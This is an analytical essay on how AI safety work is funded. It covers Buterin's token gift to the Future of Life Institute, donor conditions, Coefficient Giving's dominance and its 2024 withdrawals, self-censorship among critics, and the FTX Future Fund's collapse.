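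Few people were trading the tokens, so Buterin expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for them. By his account, it got about $500 million. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, fit that figure reasonably well. They show $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, of which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* attributes $665.8 million to Buterin. They also show losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. If all these losses came from the tokens, the institute raised about $452 million from them.

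The year before, donors had given the institute $482,000. In 2021 it spent less than $200,000 on salaries, so it had few staff when it had to decide what to do with half a billion dollars.

In 2022 the institute made $372.7 million in grants to other charitable organisations. Much of this probably went to separate bodies that hold its endowment. The institute had net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025 and says an endowment covered most of it. Some of the grant money may also have gone to a new charity that supports the Future of Life Foundation, the institute's sister organisation. According to Siviq, that charity held $147.7 million at the end of 2022. Outsiders cannot easily follow the gift because most of it is no longer on the institute's balance sheet.

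Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. The institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build general AI, including Musk, who paid for its first research grants. An organisation that had to raise money for its budget every year would find that policy much harder to keep.

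Buterin has since said that he and the institute differ on strategy. He favours "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means developing tools such as secure hardware and pandemic-detection systems, and he has less faith in regulation. MEXC reports that he supports some of the institute's recent moves but worries about its shift towards large-scale political action.

The institute's accounts partly support his worry. Its spending on media and outreach tripled from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, but the rest of its budget also grew, so outreach's share rose only from 11 to 12.5 per cent. These figures may understate the shift because they leave out any political work the institute funds through grants.

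The institute campaigns in ways its largest donor dislikes, so it has not let him choose its conclusions. But few people outside it can correct its mistakes. The five people listed as its officers and directors in 2014 all appear in its 2024 filing. If they were badly wrong about how to reduce the danger from AI, neither Buterin nor any other donor could stop them by withholding money.

### Conditions can also block honest changes

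Suppose Buterin had required the institute to divide its money equally among AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons for 20 years. The condition would have protected him from a broken promise by preventing a drift into political campaigns about AI. But it would also have held researchers to what he believed in 2021, so the institute couldn't have concentrated on AI even if new evidence showed that AI was the greatest danger.

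Musk's alleged condition about openness has the same weakness. A charity might agree to publish all its work and later find that publishing a powerful AI system would help people build weapons. A court that enforced the condition would then be enforcing the founders' 2015 opinion about safety. The requirement to stay a nonprofit is easier to defend, because it limits who may profit from the research without constraining the findings.

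### Terms between full control and none

**A stated purpose** works best when outsiders can check compliance without judging the research. "Remain a nonprofit" or "publish results whatever they show" is easier to check than "promote safe AI", which both sides of almost any dispute can claim to be doing. The donor should also specify what happens if the recipient breaks the terms. In the UCLA case, the endowment was to move to another Californian medical school. Such a clause protects the purpose without returning money to the donor, and it gives the other school a reason to monitor whether UCLA complies.

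Staged payments limit what a donor can lose. If a donor pledges $20 million in four equal yearly instalments and the charity abandons its purpose after the first, the donor can stop paying and lose only $5 million. Musk's quarterly payments gave him this protection. Stopping them took effect at once, while his lawsuit took nearly two years to fail. But the threat of stopping payments could also make researchers avoid conclusions that the donor dislikes. Donors can reduce this danger by promising to pay unless a named outsider finds that the charity has broken a specific term.

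Buterin would have needed a different arrangement, because the tokens might have lost most of their value while he waited. He could have asked the institute to sell them at once and put any proceeds above $25 million in a separate fund that would release a share each year. That would have given everyone time to plan for a gift about 20 times larger than expected.

**A time limit** can apply to the conditions or to the money. Conditions that lapse after ten years protect a donor from a quick reversal without binding researchers who have since learnt more. If the charity must instead spend the gift within ten years, it eventually has to persuade new donors that its work is worth funding. But it also has less security, and may make hurried grants as the deadline approaches.

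An independent board can judge whether a change of plan is honest, which no clause written in advance can do. Its members must not have given the money or draw salaries from it, and they cannot all be founders of the organisation. Musk was not an independent check on OpenAI while he was both its co-chair and one of its largest donors. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor to the Future of Life Institute, has one of the five votes on its board and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other members.

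OpenAI shows how a board's independence can weaken as the stakes grow. After the 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit held about a quarter of the company, worth some $130 billion. OpenAI cites this wealth as evidence that the charity gained from the change. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that all but one of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the company's board. If the interests of the charity and the company conflict, nearly everyone voting on the charity's behalf will also owe duties to the company. A donor who wants a board to protect a gift should therefore ask who appoints its members, who can remove them and what other posts they hold.

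## Open Philanthropy and dependence on one funder

The Future of Life Institute can disregard its largest donor because it already has his money, but most AI safety groups have to raise more every few years, and the largest share comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was tiny. By 2026 it was funding so much of the work that a line of research could end if its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, changed their minds.

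### Who controls the money

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures funds them. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its role for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". In a passage reprinted under the forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), chief executive Alexander Berger recalls that in the early days the whole approval process was an email to Tuna. The couple later left more decisions to the staff, then became more involved again.

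Moskovitz says he has one vote on the organisation's board and no structural control, and that his apparent power comes from the lack of other funders. That lack does give him a good deal of power. His colleagues can outvote him on the board, but if Good Ventures declines to pay for a grant, the staff have to find another donor or drop it.

The new name was partly meant to attract such donors, since many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. By then the couple had given away more than $4 billion with Open Philanthropy's help. Coefficient Giving (2025) pointed out that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5 per cent of their wealth, often because they doubted they could find good opportunities. The organisation turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. The old name had also become a poor fit,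 because "Open" referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency in 2014. Staff then published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped doing this as the organisation grew.

Other donors gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reports that most of the outside money went to global health, so it probably did little to make AI safety groups less dependent on Good Ventures.

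### How large a share

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe. In her October 2026 map, she attributes about $2.034 billion of the field's $2.879 billion in funding, or 71 per cent, to Coefficient Giving.

The total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, so it does not measure money spent. Transfers can make the same dollar count twice. If Coefficient Giving gives $10 million to a regranting fund and the fund passes $8 million on to researchers, a map that lists both payments shows $18 million. Projections count money that donors have not yet given and might still withhold.

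Coefficient Giving's own totals allow a rough check of Weiss-Blatt's figure. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These add up to about $1.52 billion. If Weiss-Blatt's figure includes all of it, about $515 million is left for 2015 to 2023, or $57 million a year. That is plausible for a field that spent roughly $40 million in 2019. A more exact comparison has become harder because each fund now shows its own featured grants instead of sharing a central database.

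Coefficient Giving's share would still be 55 per cent if $1 billion of projected spending were removed from both its figure and the total, provided that the figures for everyone else are accurate.

Dependence on Coefficient Giving is also growing. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Coefficient Giving's staff encourage strong grantees to plan larger budgets. A group that triples its budget with one funder's money will have much more to replace if that funder leaves.

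A crash in AI companies could shrink the budgets of several large funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI, and Good Ventures has a stake in Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not list, and by default stop entering new ones. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work.

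Readers of the announcement pieced together a list of the affected areas, which included the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, some work on gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to take up digital minds but had not yet done so. Good Ventures also stopped supporting some groups tied to the rationalist community, notably Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

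Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before it told the public. Berger apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and called reliance on one funder a "structural risk". People who had been planning to apply had to rely on rumour. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, received an email about his own case and heard the rest "through the grapevine". The lack of a list also made it harder for other donors to step in, as Good Ventures had said it hoped they would, because they could not fill gaps they did not know about.

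Moskovitz spent hours answering critics under the announcement. He first agreed with Habryka's guess that reputation was one of the main reasons, and added that odd-sounding work harmed the whole movement as well as him and Tuna. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on people, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew his agreement because readers were reducing everything he said to public relations, which he called "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame".

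He put more weight on energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he described as "more finite than capital". He had to think about and answer for every area he funded. After long consideration, he was still not convinced that insect welfare deserved money that could help chickens or pigs, and he wanted somebody who felt strongly about it to take over. He also did not want to learn again that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform.

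Giving the money to a separate fund would not have solved this. Moskovitz had once proposed doing so, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. Many people in San Francisco held him responsible for Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz's only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.

Finally, he wanted other large donors to give alongside him. While Sam Bankman-Fried was giving, Moskovitz had felt that the number of large donors was growing, and after FTX collapsed he "became quite fixated" on finding more. He expected the cuts to push both grantees and Open Philanthropy's staff to look for other funders.

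Much of this is an ordinary choice of cause. A donor who is unpersuaded by the case for helping insects may leave that work to others. But Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted to reduce the danger from AI, and Habryka accused Good Ventures of "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" within that cause. Researchers who expect to lose their funding over one line of inquiry about AI minds may avoid it even when it bears on how to control AI systems. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

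Other commenters doubted that the cuts would protect anyone's reputation, since most of the hostile press coverage was about work that Good Ventures would keep funding. Habryka thought that strange ideas had attracted donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, and that the movement would attract fewer donors without such ideas.

Because of the cuts, Open Philanthropy's budget after 2024 reflected what two donors felt able to defend as well as what its staff thought most valuable. Berger agreed that staff would now be unable to make a "non-trivial" part of what they considered their most valuable grants. Some people in the movement had been treating the budget as an expert judgement of which problems mattered most, and one commenter knew several who had used it to guide their own giving or careers.

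Affected groups looked for other funding, with mixed success. One was Rethink Priorities, a research group that had published studies of shrimp and insect welfare. A commenter in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reported that another donor, the Navigation Fund, had promised to support the group's insect work through 2026. The commenter said the group's other invertebrate and wild-animal projects had no secure funding, and its work on digital minds had some money but no long-term commitment.

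Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It reopened funding for work on digital minds and agreed to consider some futurist research and more "right-of-center AI policy" work. Habryka had said in the same thread that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. One commenter replied "This is false", and others pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, for work on immigration, and to the American Conservative Union's criminal-justice programme. The 2025 change suggests that Habryka was at least partly right, since agreeing to consider more right-of-center work implies that Good Ventures had been limiting it. His relations with the donor have also improved a little. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, and Manifund lists Moskovitz among the programme's first funders.

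### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have given one of the few detailed accounts of pressure towards self-censorship. Despite that pressure, in 2021 they released a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which they considered by far the most influential in the field. They argued that it builds particular moral values into seemingly neutral analysis, and that people with other values might think its advice increases the danger.

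In a forum post, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer (2021) calls the paper the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. The published text was the twenty-eighth version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Senior scholars warned Cremer and Kemp in private that criticising the movement's central figures would prevent them from getting money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to stop publication, mostly for fear of offending funders. Others thanked the pair but did not want their own names connected with the argument. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

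Several funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, offered to find money for in-depth criticism of the movement. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions. Someone replying from Open Philanthropy's side said that whoever had issued the warnings had not spoken for the organization. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, said he was interested in paying for critiques.

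If the funders meant what they wrote, people had tried to block a paper on the funders' supposed behalf even though no funder had threatened anyone. Self-censorship can therefore occur without a funder demanding it. Public reassurance helps, but it is easy to give, and a critic whose application fails a year later cannot tell whether the criticism was the reason.

Several commenters thought the paper covered too much and asserted points it should have argued, so some reviewers may instead have opposed it on its merits and mentioned funding as friendly advice. Cremer does not name the scholars or say exactly what they did, and one commenter asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice. She reports that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That fits her account, but it could also be because the people who knew the criticised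 views best found the most to object to.

The commenters then argued about when a funder may drop a critic. One thought that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another answered that funders should never require agreement, and a third asked why an animal-rights charity should not prefer applicants who care about animals. Most of them could accept a rule that funders judge rigour and ignore conclusions. But a funder who finds a view obviously right will tend to find the arguments against it weak, and a critic turned down by a dominant funder has few others to try.

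### Donor discretion and expert grantmaking

Cremer wanted effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies and give ordinary members some control over grants. The philosopher David Thorstad questions the discretion of donors more generally. He argues that although effective altruists say they follow reason and evidence, much of the available money goes to whatever a few people, first Bankman-Fried and now Tuna and Moskovitz, consider worth funding. He worries that rich people find it hard to criticise the institutions that made them rich, and that they tend to apply the methods of their own industry in fields where those methods may not work. He draws both worries from the history of Roman philanthropy under Christianity and of American industrialists in the Gilded Age.

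One critic objected that this was psychology instead of argument, and that Thorstad should name a neglected reform and show that it deserved the money. The critic added that one could dismiss Thorstad the same way, as a humanities professor whose colleagues expect him to dislike billionaires. Another commenter replied that it is fair to raise a funder's possible conflict of interest because outsiders cannot check its private reasoning, whereas anyone can check a philosophy paper by reading it. He said he would be just as wary if professors controlled most of the money. His reply is a good one for decisions like the 2024 cuts, which Good Ventures announced without listing them and Moskovitz declined to explain case by case.

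Thorstad's first worry also has some evidence against it. Open Philanthropy funded campaigns against mass imprisonment when effective altruists showed little interest in them, so its donors probably moved the movement to the left on that issue. But prison reform does not threaten the source of anyone's technology fortune.

Defenders of expert grantmaking compare it with what donors do on their own. Most people give to causes that matter to them personally, and nothing in philanthropy moves money from failures to successes as profit does in business. Coefficient Giving's best example is lead poisoning, which contributes to about a million deaths a year but attracted only $10 million to $15 million a year from philanthropists. Its staff brought together twelve partners who committed more than $125 million. The results can be measured. In Bangladesh, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels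 had fallen by about 30 per cent after researchers found lead in turmeric and the food regulator acted.

For AI safety, the defence has to rest on other evidence. Open Philanthropy entered the field seven years before ChatGPT, which was a good decision. Its staff can also move quickly. In 2026 they approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. But Coefficient Giving accepts that formal estimates of cost-effectiveness are less useful for grants meant to make a rare catastrophe less likely. Its complaint about philanthropy's poor feedback also applies to its own AI grants, where it has the least competition.

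In 2024 the donors overruled the experts, which complicates the defence further. Moskovitz wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement. Someone who believes in expert grantmakers should want them to have several donors, so that no single donor can overrule them.

Having more funders would make good projects less likely to go without money, but it would also make harmful projects more likely to get it. Suppose each funder judges independently, mistakenly rejecting one good project in five and approving one harmful project in ten. Going from one funder to three cuts a good project's chance of going without money from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but raises a harmful project's chance of getting money from 10 per cent to 27 per cent. A commenter on the Good Ventures cuts cited FTX, which had quickly paid for things that embarrassed everyone else, and argued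 that a movement with many donors loses the ability to stop that. Having several funders makes sense where most mistakes merely waste money, but the case for a single careful funder is stronger in work such as research on dangerous viruses, where one bad project could do great harm.

### Two donors and one funding gap

A dominant donor can also discourage other donors from giving. Suppose a charity needs $1 million. One donor could pay all of it, and a smaller donor has $300,000 to give. The effect of the smaller donor's gift depends on how the large donor decides how much to give.

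| Large donor's rule | Charity's income if the small donor gives nothing | Charity's income if the small donor gives $300,000 | What the small gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap is left | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Pay half the budget | $500,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Match other gifts, up to half the budget | Nothing | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Under the first rule, the small donor's gift only saves the large donor $300,000. A small donor who likes the large donor's other projects may not mind, but anyone else will give elsewhere, leaving the charity with one funder. This effect is called crowding out. If the large donor expects this and waits for others to give first, both may hold back, and the charity cannot hire anyone in the meantime.

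If the large donor pays only half the budget, the small donor's gift adds its full amount to the charity's funds. But the charity is then $200,000 short even when the small donor gives, and $500,000 short when nobody else does. That could force a young group, or one with an unpopular subject, to close. A charity may also learn to ask for $2 million when it needs $1 million. A funder could ease the rule in by paying the whole budget at first and lowering its share over several years, on dates fixed in advance. Matching gives the small donor the most influence, but only if the large donor would really withhold its money when the small donor doesn't give.

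Yudkowsky suspected that Open Philanthropy's grant had crowded out other gifts to MIRI during its 2016 fundraiser. Such crowding out can also affect people's career choices. One commenter on the Good Ventures cuts regretted having discouraged others from "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Leading figures in the movement had relied on two large funders, and when one collapsed, there were fewer mid-sized donors than there might have been.

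A funder's dominance can also affect efforts to bring in other funders. Habryka worked on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors give money away. He says that Open Philanthropy refused to pay for the programme's development and that Open Philanthropy staff discouraged him from working on it. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, who already gave through such programmes. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged the work, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

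A larger current example comes from global health, where Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion in November 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, the charity evaluator. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) told other donors that the money would make additional donations somewhat less effective but would not close the funding gap, and asked them to keep giving. A comment in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, about an earlier gift, suggested that other donors might now fund rival evaluators with different methods. Crowding out small donors in this way could be useful, because their money would fund a second opinion on which programmes to support.

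### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Concentrated funding also exposes the movement to political attack. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks drew on research by Weiss-Blatt, which put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt describes the result as top-down and "not a grassroots movement". Sacks cited a poll as evidence that "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

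Others have since repeated the charge. Mizell (2026) reported it for Fox News in September, in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. In October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" through political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown.

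Some published figures are much too large. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, and calls the article deceptive. According to the Post, a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. That is twice Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field, which includes projections, so the Post's figure probably counts money for malaria, farm animals and housing. By the Post's own account, only about $611 million, roughly a tenth, went to political candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations.

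Open Philanthropy told Sacks that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders of both parties share its concerns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. He also noted that most people worry much less about extinction than about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Donors were paying to spread the fear of extinction, so if they had manufactured the public's fears, that one would presumably be more common. The poll also gives Sacks little support, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and economies, and the gap between them cannot show how much influence one American foundation had.

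To prove coordination, a critic would need evidence such as agreed messages, instructions from the funder, or grants that depended on taking a position. A shared donor is not enough, because a funder that selects groups with similar views can end up with grantees who sound alike even if they never speak to one another. For the same reason, a senator who hears one warning from ten groups with a common funder has not heard ten independent opinions, and the groups should not present their views as independent.

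In 2024, Moskovitz had already described his anxiety about "potential retribution" for his political giving. Cutting funding for work on shrimp, insects and digital minds did little to protect him from such retribution, since the attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted AI safety, where he had kept his funding and was expanding it.

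## The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, effective altruism seemed to be becoming less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give nearly all of it away. His Future Fund opened in February and gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes. In November, FTX collapsed with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and the fund's staff resigned.

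### How effective altruists recruited Bankman-Fried

Thiel, Musk and Moskovitz were already rich when they began funding this work, whereas Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when William MacAskill persuaded him in 2013 that he could do the most good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried nodded along and answered, "Yep. That makes sense," according to a profile quoted in a comment on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022).

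In 2017, after a few years at a Wall Street trading firm, Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency trader Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes Alameda as an effective altruist project from the start. The founders planned to donate half the profits, and nearly all the early staff belonged to the movement, as did the backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent ether worth $110 million.

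Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019. By 2022, MacAskill was calling himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on a podcast. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" FTX also used the movement's language in its advertising. One advertisement paired a photograph of Bankman-Fried with the line "I want to make the biggest global impact for good". So the movement gave him something in return for his money, since customers might reasonably trust an exchange more if its owner seemed to want nothing for himself.

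### $132 million in four months

The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. They treated the first year as a test of different ways to find projects. In June the Future Fund (2022) published its results so far:

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
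| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |

The open call gave people three weeks to apply and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 per cent. The fund's staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but most of the applications they liked came from people who were already effective altruists or worked in the fund's areas. Reading the applications took so long that staff thought they could do more than twice as much good per hour in other ways, and they planned no further call for the time being.

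The fund's staff were much happier with regranting. The Future Fund (2022) had begun in February by inviting 21 people to give away its money part-time, and by June it had more than 100 of these regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor found a project and recommended a grant. The staff checked the proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from a law firm.

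The fund based regrantors' pay partly on the volume of their grants, which could have tempted them to spend carelessly. But more than half had made no grants by June, so the temptation can't have been very strong.

More of Bankman-Fried's money went to enlarging effective altruism, the movement he came from, than to any other area. Effective altruism received $34 million, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes and $20 million for AI.

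By 1 September the staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors over $50 million. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds the two figures, though the $160 million may already include the $50 million.

### What MacAskill and Habryka feared

MacAskill set out his hopes and worries that year in *EA and the current funding situation*. In 2013, about a dozen people had worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's, on starting salaries of £15,000 and a daily lunch of baguettes and hummus. By the time he wrote, the movement could expect about $2 billion a year from a 5 per cent return on its donors' fortunes alone. If the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022, that would be $1.2 billion less than the return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang.

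MacAskill worried about extravagance, among other things. Somebody who lives on rice and beans and gives away part of their income is probably sincere, because a fraud would find that hard to keep up. When somebody flies business class, an outsider can't tell whether they are saving time for important work or enjoying the luxury. MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried for being a vegan and driving a Corolla. But a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if a pretender would find it hard to make, and driving a modest car is hardly a sacrifice for a billionaire.

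He also worried that "people will be incentivised to believe whatever will help them get funding", which would be distortion. To prevent this, he proposed having more funders, including regrantors, and encouraging criticism. His third worry was that easy money would keep mediocre projects going, so he wanted the movement to celebrate charities that chose to close after poor results.

MacAskill summed up his advice as "judicious ambition". He urged people to avoid needless luxury but also to start projects that could use very large sums, even if each dollar achieved a little less. He thought the movement might be more likely to fail by doing too little than by doing harm.

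Oliver Habryka of Lightcone was more worried about trust. He wrote *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* for a private conference and published it in 2022. While the movement had little money, its members could assume that newcomers shared their aims, because there was little else to attract them. Habryka thought this would soon stop being true. He feared a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so the bad drive out the good.

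He thought it "not implausible" that within five years, some people would work full-time to get particular leaders of the movement to give them money or status. He had seen something like this around Peter Thiel. He added in reply to a comment that people who had happily accepted low salaries were already less content now that less committed colleagues earned far more.

Habryka also noticed that the money was changing his own thinking. He had begun to ask which plans could absorb all the funding instead of which were most likely to succeed, and he thought this had made him worse at his job. He could see the appeal of spending the money to bring in far more of the world's talent, but he very tentatively concluded that the movement should give up that growth to protect the trust its early members had in one another.

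One reader objected that predicting a loss of trust could help cause it. Another suggested paying less than industry does, as Habryka's organisation did, but admitted that lower pay would deter greedy people and would not deter well-meaning people who were bad at the work.

Habryka and MacAskill disagreed mainly about whether good projects could grow with more money. Habryka knew of none that he thought would, and MacAskill accepted that few or no organisations working on AI, the worst biological risks or building the movement could use such sums. The fund's open call attracted fewer founders and fewer large-scale projects than the staff had hoped, which supports Habryka's view. MacAskill's case is stronger for global health, where charities can use more money to hand out more mosquito nets, but the fund had been set up to improve the long-term future.

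Habryka called the movement's wealth "ultimately borrowed" and warned that donors might take it back if they saw people misusing it. The money was more literally borrowed than he knew, but he was worried about people exploiting Bankman-Fried rather than about what Bankman-Fried might be doing to others. MacAskill did say that FTX could crash, and treated this as a risk to the size of the budget.

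### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Some people in the movement had known for years that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues distrusted him. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other Alameda managers offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. In a document prepared beforehand, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He stayed, and all four resigned along with about half of the 30 staff.

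TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy around this time. At least three people spoke to MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. According to TIME's sources, the warnings covered dishonesty, poor controls and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, was with Mac Aulay just after one of her calls to MacAskill, and recalls that he "basically took Sam's side". None of those who gave warnings had reported a specific crime or foreseen the later fraud. A former employee points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that staff who left before FTX existed could not have seen for themselves what it later did with customers' deposits.

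MacAskill gave his account in *Personal reflections on FTX* (April 2024). He remembers people calling Bankman-Fried reckless, a bad manager and too ready to double down. He says he had no view on who was right and relied most on the investor closest to the dispute, who cut back but kept investing. He asked this investor, who saw no need for Bankman-Fried to leave the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019, which MacAskill attributes to a reform of the board.

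According to MacAskill, the people who left Alameda had predicted that it would fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, MacAskill and several of those people concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One former employee wrote that it had seemed right to admit defeat, since "he's the one with the billions". Some of Bankman-Fried's old critics traded on FTX, took grants from the Future Fund or became regrantors.

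This reasoning confused the prediction that Alameda would lose money with the separate charge that Bankman-Fried lied. Alameda's success was good evidence against the prediction but no evidence against the charge, because a trader who deceives people may get rich sooner than one who does not.

A commenter who replied to MacAskill had different reasons for concern. In November 2021 the commenter had estimated a 10 per cent annual chance that FTX's customers would lose money, mostly from hacks or bad investments. He had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own token, and he had advised against putting FTX's name on the fund. He told all this to one person, who later remembered hardly any of it. He lowered his estimate to 5 per cent after FTX attracted well-known investors and passed an audit. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

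He had not predicted fraud, but his estimates should still have mattered to anyone relying on the fund. An annual risk of 10 per cent implies about a 41 per cent chance of collapse within five years, and even 5 per cent a year implies 23 per cent. That risk is tolerable for an investor with a hundred companies but not for a charity that gets most of its income from one of them.

### What the inquiries examined

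Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed about a dozen of the movement's projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME counted $33 million in grants from the fund to organisations connected with MacAskill, about a fifth of the fund's giving. Fortune (2022) noted that one of them, Longview Philanthropy, had listed both men as advisers. These were well-known longtermist groups that another funder might also have chosen, so the grants do not prove favouritism. But the Effective Ventures charities would have found it awkward to question a donor when two of their trustees worked with his foundation.

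The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated the British charity. It found no improper conduct or mismanaged conflict of interest. It also found that the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts, and that it was not always clear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz for a separate investigation, which involved dozens of interviews and tens of thousands of documents. Halperin (2023), the former prosecutor who led it, reported finding no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. At Bankman-Fried's trial, three of his former colleagues testified that only the four of them had known.

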